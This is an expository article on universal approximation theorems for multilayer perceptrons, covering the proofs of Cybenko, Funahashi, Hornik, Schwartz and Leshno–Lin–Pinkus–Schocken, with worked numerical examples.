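# Pinkus's theorem and the universal approximation of continuous functions by multilayer perceptrons

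## What does it mean to say that a network can approximate any continuous function?

A universal approximation theorem describes which functions a kind of neural network can approximate. The best-known one is about the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that alternates affine maps (multiply by a matrix, add a constant vector) with one fixed nonlinear function applied to each coordinate, and ends in an affine map. Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (1993) that an MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate every continuous function as closely as one likes if and only if its nonlinear function is not a polynomial. The result is also named after Allan Pinkus, whose survey *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* (1999) became the standard reference. The precise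 claim depends on what "approximate" means and where the inputs may lie.

### The network

An MLP with one hidden layer turns an input x, a list of n numbers, into a single number:

f(x) = Σ c_j σ(w_j·x + b_j), where j runs from 1 to r.

Each σ(w_j·x + b_j) is a hidden unit, or neuron. It takes the dot product of the input with a weight vector w_j, adds a threshold b_j (also called the bias), and applies the activation function σ, which is the same in every unit. The output is a sum of the units weighted by the output weights c_j, and the number of units r is the width. Common activation functions are the ReLU, max{0, t}; the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which increases smoothly from 0 to 1; and the step function H(t), which is 1 for t ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. If σ is the ReLU, then |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x), so a network of width 2 with weights 1 and −1, thresholds 0 and output weights 1 computes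 |x|. Leshno and colleagues subtract the threshold instead of adding it, which makes no difference because it can have either sign. Adding a constant to the output doesn't enlarge the set of functions the network can represent, because a unit with zero weights is already a constant. A network with several outputs is several such sums side by side, so the theory only needs to consider one output.

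A second hidden layer takes the first layer's outputs as its inputs. The first layer computes h_1 = σ(W_1 x + b_1), where the rows of the matrix W_1 are the weight vectors and σ acts on each coordinate. The second computes h_2 = σ(W_2 h_1 + b_2), and so on up to h_L, and the output is f(x) = c·h_L. The depth is L, the number of hidden layers, as in Mukherjee and Talukdar's *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026). Many authors also count the output layer, so they call a network with one hidden layer a two-layer network. A network is shallow if L = 1 and deep if L is 2 or more. Without σ, f would be affine at any depth, because a composition of affine maps is affine.

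Doubts about how much one hidden layer can do date from the perceptron, a single step unit that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. With two inputs, it outputs 1 on one side of a straight line and 0 on the other, so it cannot compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two bits and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Call its weights u and v and its bias b. To output 0 at (0,0), it needs b < 0; to output 1 at (1,0) and (0,1), it needs u + b ≥ 0 and v + b ≥ 0. Adding the last two gives u + v + b ≥ −b > 0, so it also outputs 1 at (1,1), where XOR is 0. A hidden layer of two step units solves the problem: H(x_1 + x_2 − 1/2) − H(x_1 + x_2 − 3/2) agrees with XOR on all four inputs. But matching four points is little evidence about functions in general. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the perceptron's limits in 1969 but left open whether more layers would do better, as Hornik, Stinchcombe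 and White recall in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (1989). By the late 1980s multilayer networks were doing well in applications, but nobody knew whether these successes reflected a general capacity or were, in the words of Hornik and colleagues, "merely flukes".

### Close in what sense, and where

A function is continuous when small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. Both x² and |x| are continuous, but the step function is not, because it jumps at 0. The theorem compares a continuous target with a network on a compact set. In ordinary space, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval [0,1] or a filled square with its edges. Images whose pixels have brightness between 0 and 1 also lie in a compact set.

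The set must be both closed and bounded. The interval (0,1] is bounded but not closed, because it leaves out its endpoint 0. On this interval, 1/x is continuous but grows without limit near 0, while a network with a continuous σ stays bounded there, so the network's error is unbounded. The whole real line is closed but unbounded. A ReLU network is linear beyond its last bend, so its error in approximating x² on the whole line also grows without limit. On a compact set, a continuous function has a largest value and is uniformly continuous: for each tolerance ε, there is a single distance δ such that any two inputs in the set within δ of each other have outputs within ε. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, singles out uniform continuity as the basis of many constructive proofs.

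The error is the largest deviation, max |f(x) − g(x)| over the compact set, also called the uniform norm of f − g. If the largest deviation is small, the average error is small too, but an approximant with a small average error can still be far from f at some points. For example, if the target is 0 on [0,1] and the approximant is 0 except for a spike of height 1 and width 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.01, but the largest deviation is 1. Zhao notes that an approximant with small average error can behave badly in regions where data are very rare.

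A family of functions is dense if, for every continuous function on the set and every ε > 0, some member of the family is within ε of that function. Fractions are dense among the real numbers in the same way. No fraction equals √2, but 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on get arbitrarily close to it. The closure of a family is everything its members can approximate to any accuracy, so a family is dense when its closure contains all the continuous functions. The straight lines on [0,1] are not dense. Their closure contains only straight lines, and the closest one to x² is x − 1/8, which has a maximum error of 1/8.

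A family of networks is universal if it is dense in this sense on every compact set. For any given target function, compact set and tolerance, the theorem guarantees that a suitable width and set of weights exist. The width may depend on all three, so one width may not work for all targets.

### Three different claims

Approximation is weaker than exact representation. Two ReLU units give |x| exactly, but no finite number of them gives x², since a finite sum of ReLU units is made of straight pieces. Networks with the logistic sigmoid cannot give |x| exactly, because they are differentiable everywhere and |x| has a corner. In *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, Hutter uses this kind of argument to show that shallow networks never contain every continuous function, even when they can approximate all of them. Andrey Kolmogorov proved an exact representation theorem in 1957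 that also bounds the number of units. But it requires a different one-variable function for each target, whereas an MLP keeps the same σ throughout, and Hornik and colleagues concluded that the theorem could not explain the success of networks in practice.

Interpolation also requires exact agreement, but only at finitely many data points, which is much easier. A shallow network with T hidden units and any continuous nonpolynomial σ can match T arbitrary values at T distinct points. Splitting points into two classes takes even fewer units. Eric Baum showed in 1988 that T points in n dimensions need only T/n step units, rounded up, if they lie in general position (no unlucky alignments). Hutter applies this count to MNIST, which has 70,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Once the images are nudged very slightly at random to remove alignments, 90 units can divide them into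 any two classes, and 360 can assign all ten digit labels. These results don't constrain the network between the data points, so a network that agrees with x² at 0, 1/2 and 1 may take any value at 1/4.

### A staircase of step units

In one variable, density has a proof that can be checked by hand. Suppose f on [0,1] has Lipschitz constant C, meaning that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|. Mukherjee and Talukdar take m to be C/ε rounded up and cut the interval into m equal parts. The first unit is on from the start and sets the output to f(0). Each later unit switches on at a cut and adds the change in f since the previous cut. The network therefore outputs, at every x, the value of f at the last cut at or before x. That cut is at most 1/m away, so the error is at most C/m ≤ ε.

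For x² on [0,1] the constant is C = 2, because |x² − y²| = |x + y||x − y| ≤ 2|x − y|. An error of 0.1 therefore takes 20 units, and an error of 0.01 takes 200. With 20 units, the unit at j/20 has output weight (2j − 1)/400 for j ≥ 1. The error is largest at x = 1, where the staircase has height 0.95² = 0.9025 and is 0.0975 too low. These unit counts are upper bounds, and x² needs fewer. The first unit is unnecessary because its weight is f(0) = 0. Five units are enough for an error of 0.1 if the steps divide the range of x² into equal heights, instead of dividing [0,1] into equal widths, and each step is set at the middle of the values it covers.

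A Lipschitz constant makes this argument simpler but is not necessary. The square root has no Lipschitz constant on [0,1] because it is infinitely steep at 0, but it is uniformly continuous. Parts of width ε² keep its error below ε, so 100 units are enough for an error below 0.1. Every continuous function on [0,1] is uniformly continuous, so the staircase shows that step networks can approximate all of them. The staircase can have jumps because the error measures only how far apart the two functions' values are.

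The construction from steps does not carry over directly to the plane, where the natural replacement for a step is a tile. Tiles could be built from products such as H(x_1)H(x_2), which is 1 on a quarter of the plane and 0 elsewhere, but no shallow network of step units equals this function on a square around the corner. A step unit jumps by the same amount all along a straight line, whereas each edge of the quarter-plane stops at the corner. Units with other lines cannot cancel the jump along half of the line, because each meets it in at most one point. Step networks do approximate all continuous functions in the plane, but the proof has to work without these products.

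### Polynomials, and families closed under multiplication

Karl Weierstrass's 1885 theorem about polynomials is the model for all such density results. For every continuous f on an interval [a,b] and every ε > 0, there is a polynomial p with |f(x) − p(x)| < ε throughout the interval. Pinkus (2005), in *Density in Approximation Theory*, surveys the many later proofs. Sergei Bernstein's 1912 proof gives the polynomials explicitly. On [0,1], the nth polynomial is the sum, over m from 0 to n, of f(m/n) times the probability of m heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability x. For f(x) = x², the error is x(1 − x)/n, which is at most 1/(4n). The degree must be free to grow, as the straight lines showed.

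In 1937 Marshall Stone identified the properties that let polynomials approximate any continuous function on a compact set. An algebra of functions is a family that contains the sum and product of any two of its members and every constant multiple of each member. A family separates points if, for any two different inputs, some member takes different values at them. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem says that an algebra of continuous functions on a compact set is dense exactly when it separates points and there is no input at which all its members are zero. Both conditions are necessary. The polynomials in x² form an algebra on [−1,1], but each takes the same value at −1 and 1, so it differs from the function x by at least 1 at one of those points. Polynomials without a constant term are all zero at 0, so they cannot approximate the constant function 1.

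Surprisingly, these two conditions are enough. Pinkus's proof first approximates |t| by polynomials, which shows that if g is in the closure of the algebra, so is |g|. The maximum of two functions is half their sum plus half the absolute value of their difference, so the closure also contains maxima and, similarly, minima. For a fixed input x and any other input y, the algebra has a member, by the two conditions, that equals the target f at both points. By continuity, this function is above f − ε near y. Because the set is compact, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it. The maximum of the corresponding functions is above f − ε everywhere and equals f at x, so it is below f + ε near x. Such a maximum exists for every x, and by compactness finitely many of the neighbourhoods where they are below f + ε cover the set. The minimum of the corresponding maxima is then within ε of f everywhere.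 Applied to polynomials in several variables, the theorem extends Weierstrass's result from intervals to compact sets in any dimension.

Shallow networks meet nearly all of these requirements. The sum of two shallow networks is a shallow network containing the hidden units of both, and multiplying a network by a constant only rescales its output weights. Shallow networks also separate points if σ is not constant, because then σ(a) ≠ σ(b) for some numbers a and b, and some choice of weights and threshold sends one input to a and the other to b. But the product of two shallow networks is not always a shallow network. With ReLU units, for example, x = σ(x) − σ(−x) is a network, but x² is not. Hornik and colleagues therefore began with networks that may multiply the outputs of hidden units before adding them up. Those networks form an algebra, and any continuous nonconstant σ makes them universal,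 even σ(t) = t, which produces the polynomials. An ordinary MLP has no multiplying step, but with σ(t) = cos t, the identity cos a · cos b = ½ cos(a + b) + ½ cos(a − b) turns a product of two units into a sum of two. Hornik and colleagues used that identity to extend the result from networks that multiply to networks that only add.

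## How was universality first proved for sigmoid networks?

Practical networks in the 1980s mostly used sigmoids, not cosines. Three papers published in 1989 proved that shallow sigmoid networks are universal too, each by a different method. Journals received Ken-ichi Funahashi's paper in May 1988, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White's in September, and George Cybenko's in October. In 1991, Hornik extended Cybenko's proof to a much larger class of activation functions.

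### Cybenko's proof by contradiction

In *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Cybenko (1989) assumed that σ is continuous and sigmoidal, which means that σ(t) tends to 1 as t → +∞ and to 0 as t → −∞. The function does not have to be increasing everywhere. He proved by contradiction that the networks are dense in the continuous functions on the unit cube [0,1]^n.

The proof starts with two standard theorems about continuous linear functionals. Such a functional assigns a number to each function, respects sums and multiples, and assigns small numbers to small functions. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, if a family closed under sums and multiples is not dense, then some nonzero continuous linear functional is zero on the whole family. By the Riesz representation theorem, every continuous linear functional on the continuous functions on the cube is integration against a signed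 measure μ, a finite amount of positive and negative mass spread over the cube.

The straight lines on [0,1] are a small example. Take the measure with mass 1 at 0, −2 at 1/2 and 1 at 1, for which the integral of a function h is h(0) − 2h(1/2) + h(1). This integral is 0 for every straight line and 1/2 for x². The masses have total size 4, so if a line is within δ of x² everywhere on [0,1], the two integrals differ by at most 4δ. Therefore δ is at least 1/8, which is the error of the best line, x − 1/8.

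If the networks were not dense, there would be a nonzero μ with

∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ(x) = 0 for every weight vector w and threshold b.

Cybenko calls σ discriminatory if no nonzero μ has this property. Shallow networks with a continuous discriminatory σ are therefore dense in the continuous functions on the cube. *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (Gühring, Raslan and Kutyniok, 2020) gives the same argument for any compact set. The remaining step is to show that sigmoidal functions are discriminatory.

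The next step makes the sigmoid steep. For any numbers λ and c, the function σ(λ(w·x + b) + c) is itself a hidden unit, with weight vector λw and threshold λb + c, so its integral against μ is zero. As λ grows, this unit tends to 1 on the open half-space H where w·x + b > 0, and to 0 where w·x + b < 0. On the boundary P, where w·x + b = 0, it equals σ(c) for every λ. Because the units stay bounded, their integrals converge to the integral of the limit (this is Lebesgue's bounded convergence theorem), so

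μ(H) + σ(c) μ(P) = 0 for every c.

Letting c tend to −∞ gives μ(H) = 0, and letting c tend to +∞ then gives μ(P) = 0. The measure is zero on every half-space, with or without its boundary.

The proof requires only that the unit's integral against μ converge as the unit gets steeper, which it does. The largest deviation from the step function does not shrink to zero, because a continuous unit, however steep, is always at least 1/2 away from the step function somewhere near the jump.

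If μ had only positive mass, it would have to be zero, because some half-space contains the whole cube. But μ is a signed measure, so positive and negative mass might cancel in every half-space. To rule this out, Cybenko fixes w and considers functions that depend only on w·x. The slab where w·x lies between two numbers is the difference of two half-spaces, so its measure is zero, and any step function built from such slabs has integral zero. Since w·x is bounded on the cube, these step functions can approximate sine and cosine arbitrarily closely there. Hence ∫ cos(w·x) dμ and ∫ sin(w·x) dμ are both zero. Taken over all w, these integrals make up the Fourier transform of μ. Only the zero measure has a Fourier transform that is zero everywhere, so μ = 0, which is the contradiction.

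Cybenko points out that the last fact is closely related to the universality of cosine networks. Sums of sines and cosines approximate every continuous function, so if every such sum integrates to zero against μ, then every continuous function does too.

Cybenko was also interested in classification, where the target is discontinuous because it jumps between classes. Let D be a closed set in the cube, and let the target be 1 on D and 0 elsewhere. No continuous network is close to this target everywhere. But the function max{0, 1 − d(x)/ε}, where d(x) is the distance from x to D, is continuous, equals 1 on D, and is 0 at distance ε or more. A network within 1/2 of this function, with 1/2 as the cutoff, classifies every point correctly except possibly those outside D but less than ε away from it.

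A proof by contradiction does not produce a network or bound its width. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

### Funahashi's proof by Fourier analysis

Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, assumed that σ is continuous, bounded, nonconstant and nondecreasing, and constructed the approximation for inputs in any compact set. The first step is to make the target smooth. A continuous function on a compact set extends to a continuous function on the whole space that is zero outside some bounded region. Averaging this extension over very small balls makes it infinitely differentiable and changes it very little. Its Fourier transform F(w) then falls off faster than any power of |w|, so the target is, up to a small error everywhere, a superposition of waves e^(iw·x) with w in a bounded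 box and amplitudes F(w)/(2π)^n.

Each wave then has to be built from hidden units. Funahashi used an integral formula that Irie and Miyake had published in 1988. If ψ is a function on the line with ∫ |ψ(t)| dt finite, the substitution t = w·x − s gives

∫ ψ(w·x − s) e^(is) ds = e^(iw·x) ∫ ψ(t) e^(−it) dt.

The integral on the right is a constant. If it is not zero, dividing by it expresses the wave as a superposition of units ψ(w·x − s), one for each threshold s. The logistic sigmoid cannot serve as ψ, because it approaches 1 as its input grows, so the area under it is infinite. Funahashi instead used the difference of two shifted sigmoids, ψ(t) = σ(t/δ + α) − σ(t/δ − α), which is a bump with finite area. The constant is nonzero for some δ. Otherwise the Fourier transform of the bump σ(t + α) − σ(t − α) would be zero at every frequency, so the bump would be zero and σ would have period 2α.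 A function that never decreases can be periodic only if it is constant.

The last step restricts s to a bounded range and replaces the integrals over s and w with finite sums over a grid. Because the integrand is uniformly continuous on bounded ranges, the error is uniformly small on the compact set. Each term of the sum is a bump made from two hidden units. Unlike Cybenko's proof, this one describes the network. The grid gives the hidden units' weights and thresholds, and the Fourier transform of the target determines the output weights. With N grid points per axis, the network has 2N^(n+1) hidden units, or 2,000 for two inputs and ten points per axis.

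Funahashi and Cybenko had both started with networks of two hidden layers. Funahashi proved universality for these in a technical report of May 1988 with the same title, and Cybenko had a constructive proof for them before the proof for one hidden layer.

### From cosines back to sigmoids

Hornik and colleagues had shown that networks of cosines are universal, using the Stone–Weierstrass theorem and the identity that turns products of cosines into sums. They still had to replace the cosines with sigmoids. They assumed that σ is a squashing function, meaning that it never decreases and tends to 0 at −∞ and to 1 at +∞. It may have jumps, so the step function is included.

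The replacement has two stages. The first uses the "cosine squasher" of Gallant and White, a function that is 0 up to −π/2, rises to 1 at π/2 along half a cosine wave, and stays there. Adding and subtracting shifted and rescaled copies gives the cosine exactly on any bounded interval. This is enough because w·x + b is bounded when x ranges over a compact set.

The second stage approximates the cosine squasher by a staircase of σ units. For an error ε, let Q be a whole number greater than 2/ε, and use Q − 1 units, each with output weight 1/Q. Each unit is steep enough to go from almost 0 to almost 1 while the cosine squasher rises by about 1/Q. At any point, at most one unit is partway up, and it contributes at most 1/Q, so it makes little difference whether it rises smoothly or jumps. An error of 0.1 takes 20 units. If ε is small enough, the errors for all the cosines in a network add up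 to a small total, which completes the proof.

If σ is the step function, this proves that step networks approximate every continuous function in the plane, where the construction from tiles failed. Cybenko's proof doesn't give this result, because it applies the Hahn–Banach theorem in the space of continuous functions, and step units are not continuous. For sigmoidal functions with jumps, Cybenko showed only that the average error can be made small, using the Hahn–Banach theorem in the space of integrable functions, which contains the step units.

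### Hornik's two theorems

Two years later Kurt Hornik showed that the sigmoid shape is unnecessary. The first theorem of Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, concerns average error. Let μ now be an ordinary measure, with positive mass only, that describes how often each input occurs. For p ≥ 1, the L^p error is

(∫ |f(x) − g(x)|^p dμ(x))^(1/p),

and p = 2 gives the root of the mean squared error. If σ is bounded and nonconstant, shallow networks are dense in L^p(μ), the functions f for which ∫ |f|^p dμ is finite. This holds for every finite p ≥ 1 and every finite μ, so the inputs can range over the whole space, for example with a Gaussian distribution. (The printed theorem has "unbounded" in place of "bounded", a misprint, as the abstract and the proof make clear.)

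The second theorem is that if σ is continuous as well as bounded and nonconstant, shallow networks are dense in the continuous functions on every compact set, with error measured by the largest deviation. A further theorem is that if σ is bounded, nonconstant and m times continuously differentiable, a network can approximate any m times continuously differentiable function together with all its derivatives up to order m, on any compact set.

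The table compares the assumptions for four activation functions, with error measured by the largest deviation. The third function is sigmoidal but not monotone, because it rises above 1 before settling back to it.

| Activation function | Funahashi | Hornik and colleagues | Cybenko | Hornik, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic sigmoid | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Step function | no | yes | no | no |
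| 1/(1 + e^(−t)) + e^(−t²) | no | no | yes | yes |
| cos t | no | no | no | yes |

Hornik's proof begins like Cybenko's and leads to the same question: is σ discriminatory? But steepening no longer helps, since cos(λt) only oscillates faster as λ grows. Suppose again that a signed measure integrates every hidden unit to zero. Hornik projects it onto a line in some direction and smooths the projection with a Gaussian, which gives an ordinary integrable function h. The units in that direction all integrate to zero, and a change of variables turns this into

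∫ σ(t) h(at − y) dt = 0 for every a ≠ 0 and every y.

So σ integrates to zero against every shifted and rescaled copy of h. Suppose h is not zero. Its Fourier transform is zero at frequency 0, because a unit with zero weights is constant and so the measure has total mass zero. Rescaling h moves any other zeros of the transform, so 0 is the only frequency at which the transforms of all the copies vanish. A theorem from harmonic analysis then implies that combinations of the copies approximate every integrable function whose total integral is zero, so σ integrates to zero against all of those functions too. One of them is a narrow bump at one place minus the same bump at another, so σ has the same local average everywhere and is constant, contrary to the assumption. Hence h = 0 in every direction, so the Fourier transform of the measure is zero, and so is the measure.

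The ReLU is unbounded, but Hornik notes that the theorems also apply if some finite sum of units is bounded and nonconstant. For the ReLU, one such sum is σ(t) − σ(t − 1), which is 0 up to t = 0, rises linearly to 1 at t = 1, and stays there. Some condition on σ is necessary, because a network with a polynomial σ of degree d can only produce polynomials of degree at most d. Requiring a bounded, nonconstant sum excludes polynomial σ, since every bounded polynomial is constant.

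Hornik left open whether the second theorem needs σ to be continuous, calling the problem "quite challenging". The step function shows that continuity is not always necessary. Hornik also observed that the 1989 staircase method, with small changes, works for any σ with two different finite limits at −∞ and +∞, even if σ is discontinuous. But the method does not cover bounded functions with jumps and no limits at ±∞, such as a square wave. The 1993 theorem of Leshno and colleagues covers many such functions, including the square wave, and does not require σ to be bounded on the whole line.

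### Schwartz's theorem of 1944

For continuous σ, a stronger result was already implicit in work from the 1940s. In *Some Density Problems in Multivariate Approximation*, Pinkus (2021) traces a density result of this kind to what he calls a "little known" theorem of the French mathematician Laurent Schwartz. He applies it to radial functions f(ρ‖x − a‖), which depend only on the distance from a centre a. Their sums over all centres a and scales ρ > 0 are dense exactly when f is not an even polynomial.

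Schwartz (1944), in *Sur certaines familles non fondamentales de fonctions continues*, takes a continuous function U on n-dimensional space and asks when combinations of its transformed copies fail to be dense on a compact set, with error measured by the largest deviation, as in the network theorems. If the transformations are all the shifts, rotations and changes of scale, and the compact set has an interior, the combinations fail to be dense exactly when U is polyharmonic, that is, when Δ^k U = 0 for some k. Here the Laplacian Δ is the sum of the second derivatives in the n coordinates.

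Shallow networks are a special case of Schwartz's result, though he did not discuss networks. Let U(x) = σ(x_1). Rotating, rescaling and shifting turn x_1 into w·x + b, with any nonzero weight vector w and any threshold b, so the copies of U are hidden units. Since U depends only on x_1, Δ^k U is the 2k-th derivative of σ, which is zero everywhere only if σ is a polynomial. Shallow networks are therefore universal for every continuous σ that is not a polynomial, even if σ is unbounded. The rotations are essential because without them every copy of σ(x_1) is constant in x_2, and the combinations cannot approximate a function that varies with x_2.

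Schwartz's proof also begins with a nonzero signed measure μ that integrates every copy to zero, but then it uses polynomials where Cybenko used waves. In one variable, ∫ σ(λx + b) dμ(x) = 0 for all λ and b. Polynomials are dense, so some power x^m has a nonzero integral against μ. If σ is smooth, differentiating m times with respect to λ and setting λ = 0 gives

σ^(m)(b) ∫ x^m dμ(x) = 0 for every b.

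The integral is not zero, so the mth derivative of σ is zero everywhere, and σ is a polynomial of degree less than m. If σ is only continuous, Schwartz smooths it by local averaging, applies the argument to the smoothed function, and then shrinks the averaging region to a point.

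## What does Pinkus's theorem state, and why is it true?

The theorem has two versions, one for continuous activation functions σ and one that allows σ to have jumps. In both, shallow networks are universal exactly when σ is not a polynomial, and the proof shows how to build polynomials out of hidden units.

### The two versions

*Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* gives the version for continuous σ, which states that shallow networks with unrestricted weights and thresholds are universal if and only if σ is not a polynomial. The condition is the same for any number of inputs.

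The 1993 theorem of Leshno and colleagues replaces continuity with two weaker conditions. The first is that σ is locally bounded, meaning bounded on every bounded interval. The ReLU and e^t satisfy this condition although they are unbounded on the whole line, but 1/t does not, because it is unbounded near 0. The second is that the closure of the set of points where σ is discontinuous has measure zero, meaning that intervals of arbitrarily small total length can cover it. The square wave satisfies this condition because it jumps only at isolated points. So does the function that equals sin(1/t) for t ≠ 0 and 0 at t = 0, even though it has no limit at 0 from either side.

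For such a σ, shallow networks are dense if and only if σ does not equal a polynomial almost everywhere (outside a set of measure zero). The "almost everywhere" is needed because changing a polynomial at one point doesn't make its networks dense. If σ(t) = t except that σ(0) = 5, then σ is not a polynomial, but every network with two inputs still agrees with an affine function except on finitely many lines. For the same reason, the error in this version is the largest deviation that remains after ignoring sets of measure zero. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) combines the two versions, with a continuous σ that is "not a polynomial almost everywhere". The "almost everywhere" is redundant there, because a continuous function that equals a polynomial almost everywhere equals it everywhere.

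The closure condition excludes some functions that earlier theorems cover. One example is a function σ that jumps up by 1/2^k at q_k, where q_1, q_2, and so on are the rational numbers. It never decreases and runs from 0 to 1, so it is a squashing function and is universal by the 1989 theorem of Hornik and colleagues. Its discontinuities are the rational numbers, which have measure zero, but their closure is the whole line, so the 1993 theorem does not apply. In a 1992 working paper, *Multilayer Feedforward Networks with a Non-Polynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, Leshno, Lin and colleagues described the theorem as including all the activation functions reported until then. In the published version, they wrote "almost all".

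The theorem also has a corollary about average error. Suppose the inputs lie in a compact set and their distribution puts no mass on sets of measure zero. Then shallow networks are dense in L^p, for every finite p ≥ 1, if and only if σ is not a polynomial almost everywhere. Hornik's 1991 theorem allows any finite measure on the whole space, but it requires σ to be bounded.

### Whose theorem it is

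Vladimir Lin and Allan Pinkus were mathematicians at the Technion in Haifa. Moshe Leshno and Shimon Schocken worked in the business schools of the Hebrew University and New York University. Their working paper is dated March 1992 and replaced an earlier one. According to the printed paper, the journal received it in February 1993, but Pinkus writes in his list of publications, *Articles*, that they submitted it in February 1992 and that he doesn't know the reason for the delay.

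Mukherjee and Talukdar credit the theorem to Leshno and colleagues, refer readers to the 1999 survey for the proof, and say that Pinkus attributes the result to Schwartz's 1944 work. Among other recent papers, *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* calls it "Leshno's theorem", while *On shallow feedforward neural networks with inputs from a topological space* (2025) credits all four authors.

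Pinkus's name probably became attached to the theorem through his survey, which contains both the statement and the proof for papers that need only the continuous case. Hutter, whose slides *Universality of Neural Networks* mostly follow the survey, calls it "a great 50-page review". He says he relies on a twenty-year-old paper because research on the approximation theory of networks was most active before 2000, and he lists recent work on symmetric and antisymmetric networks among the things that build on it.

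### Why a polynomial σ fails

If σ is a polynomial of degree k, every shallow network is a polynomial of degree at most k in the inputs, so extra width soon stops helping. With σ(t) = t² and inputs x and y, each unit is a combination of 1, x, y, x², xy and y², so six well-chosen units can produce every function that any larger number can.

With the same σ and a single input x, the networks are the polynomials of degree at most 2, and they stay a fixed distance away from x³. Every such polynomial q satisfies

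q(1) − 2q(1/2) + 2q(−1/2) − q(−1) = 0,

while the same combination of values of x³ is 3/2. The coefficients have total size 6, so if q is within δ of x³ on [−1,1], the two results differ by at most 6δ. Therefore δ is at least 1/4, and q(x) = 3x/4 achieves exactly that. A higher degree makes the gap smaller without closing it. On [−1,1], polynomials of degree at most k miss x^(k+1) by at least 1/2^k, which is about 0.001 for k = 10. On [−10,10] the gap for k = 10 is about 100 million.

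### From many inputs to one

Now suppose that σ is not a polynomial. The first step of the proof reduces the problem to networks with one input.

A ridge function has the form g(a·x), where a is a fixed direction vector and g is a continuous function of one variable. It is constant wherever a·x is constant, so its graph over the plane looks like a corrugated sheet. A hidden unit with a continuous σ is a ridge function with g(t) = σ(t + b). But a general sum of ridge functions can use any continuous g, and a different one for each term.

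Sums of ridge functions are dense in the continuous functions on every compact set. This follows from the universality of cosine networks, because cos(w·x + b) is a ridge function. Pinkus instead proves it with polynomials, which is more useful for building networks. The powers (a·x)^k are ridge functions, and sums of them give every polynomial. For example,

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4,

x²y = ((x + y)³ − (x − y)³ − 2y³)/6.

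To see that this always works, consider the combinations of the monomials x^j y^(k−j) for a fixed k. They form a finite-dimensional space. If the powers (ux + vy)^k did not span it, some nonzero linear functional ℓ on the space would be zero on all of them. Expanding the power gives

Σ_j C(k,j) ℓ(x^j y^(k−j)) u^j v^(k−j) = 0 for all u and v,

where C(k,j) is the binomial coefficient. The left side is a polynomial in u and v, and a polynomial that is zero everywhere has only zero coefficients. So ℓ is zero on every monomial, which is a contradiction. The argument is the same with more variables. Since polynomials are dense by the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, so are sums of ridge functions.

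The last step is to replace each ridge function with hidden units. Let f be the target, and let g_1(a_1·x) + … + g_r(a_r·x) be a sum of ridge functions within ε/2 of f on a compact set. As x ranges over the set, each a_i·x stays in a bounded interval. If networks with one input are universal, some such network is within ε/(2r) of g_i on that interval. Each of its units has the form σ(wt + b), and substituting t = a_i·x gives σ((w a_i)·x + b), an ordinary hidden unit with weight vector w a_i. Together, the units for all the g_i form a network within ε of f.

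Leshno and colleagues suspected that approximation by ridge functions is the harder half of the problem, because the other half, approximating functions of one variable with σ, is trivial for some σ. For example, if p_1, p_2, … are the polynomials with rational coefficients, σ can equal p_j(t − 2j) on each interval [2j, 2j + 1] and be linear in between. Then the single unit σ(t + 2j) equals p_j on [0,1]. These polynomials are dense in the continuous functions on [0,1], so one hidden unit can approximate any such function to any accuracy. But a single unit varies in only one direction, so with several inputs even this σ needs many units.

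### Smooth activation functions

For one input, suppose first that σ has derivatives of every order. The expression

[σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)]/h

is a network with two units, whose weights differ by h. As h shrinks to 0, it converges to its derivative with respect to w, which is xσ′(wx + b), and the convergence is uniform on any bounded interval. So xσ′(wx + b) is in the closure of the networks, even though it is usually not a network itself. Differentiating k times with respect to w gives x^k σ^(k)(wx + b), where σ^(k) is the kth derivative of σ, and setting w = 0 leaves

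x^k σ^(k)(b).

This is x^k multiplied by a constant. If the constant were zero for every threshold b, the kth derivative of σ would be zero everywhere and σ would be a polynomial of degree less than k. Since σ is not a polynomial, for every k there is a threshold that makes the constant nonzero. The closure therefore contains every power of x, hence every polynomial, and by Weierstrass's theorem every continuous function on every bounded interval.

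The suitable threshold may depend on k. For example, the second derivative of the logistic sigmoid is zero at b = 0, so a network that approximates x² this way needs a different threshold, such as b = 1.

Schwartz's proof used the same differentiation, but applied it to an integral against an unknown measure. Differentiating the networks directly gives explicit weights. For small h,

(1/h^k) Σ_j (−1)^(k−j) C(k,j) σ(jhx + b) ≈ x^k σ^(k)(b), where j runs from 0 to k.

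The left side is a network with k + 1 units, one of which (j = 0) is constant.

### Building x² and xy from softplus units

The softplus function s(t) = ln(1 + e^t) is a smooth version of the ReLU. Its second derivative at 0 is 1/4, so threshold 0 works for x². Taking the weights h and −h, which are symmetric around 0, makes the approximation more accurate and gives

x² ≈ (4/h²)[s(hx) + s(−hx) − 2 ln 2].

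To find the error, expand the sum of the two units in powers of t:

s(t) + s(−t) = 2 ln 2 + t²/4 − t⁴/96 + …

With t = hx, the network outputs x² − h²x⁴/24 plus much smaller terms. As h decreases from 0.5 to 0.1, the largest error on [−1,1] falls from about 0.01 to about 0.0004, while the output weights 4/h² grow from 16 to 400.

These weights are large because the units are nearly constant on the relevant range. At x = 1 with h = 0.1, the two units contribute about 555.517 to the output, and the network subtracts about 554.518 to get about 0.9996. The network multiplies any error in a unit's value by 400. The table shows the output at x = 1, where the correct output is 1, when each unit's value is rounded to three decimal places.

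| h | Output weight | Constant subtracted | Exact output | Output with rounded units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 22.18 | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 554.52 | 0.9996 | 0.682 |

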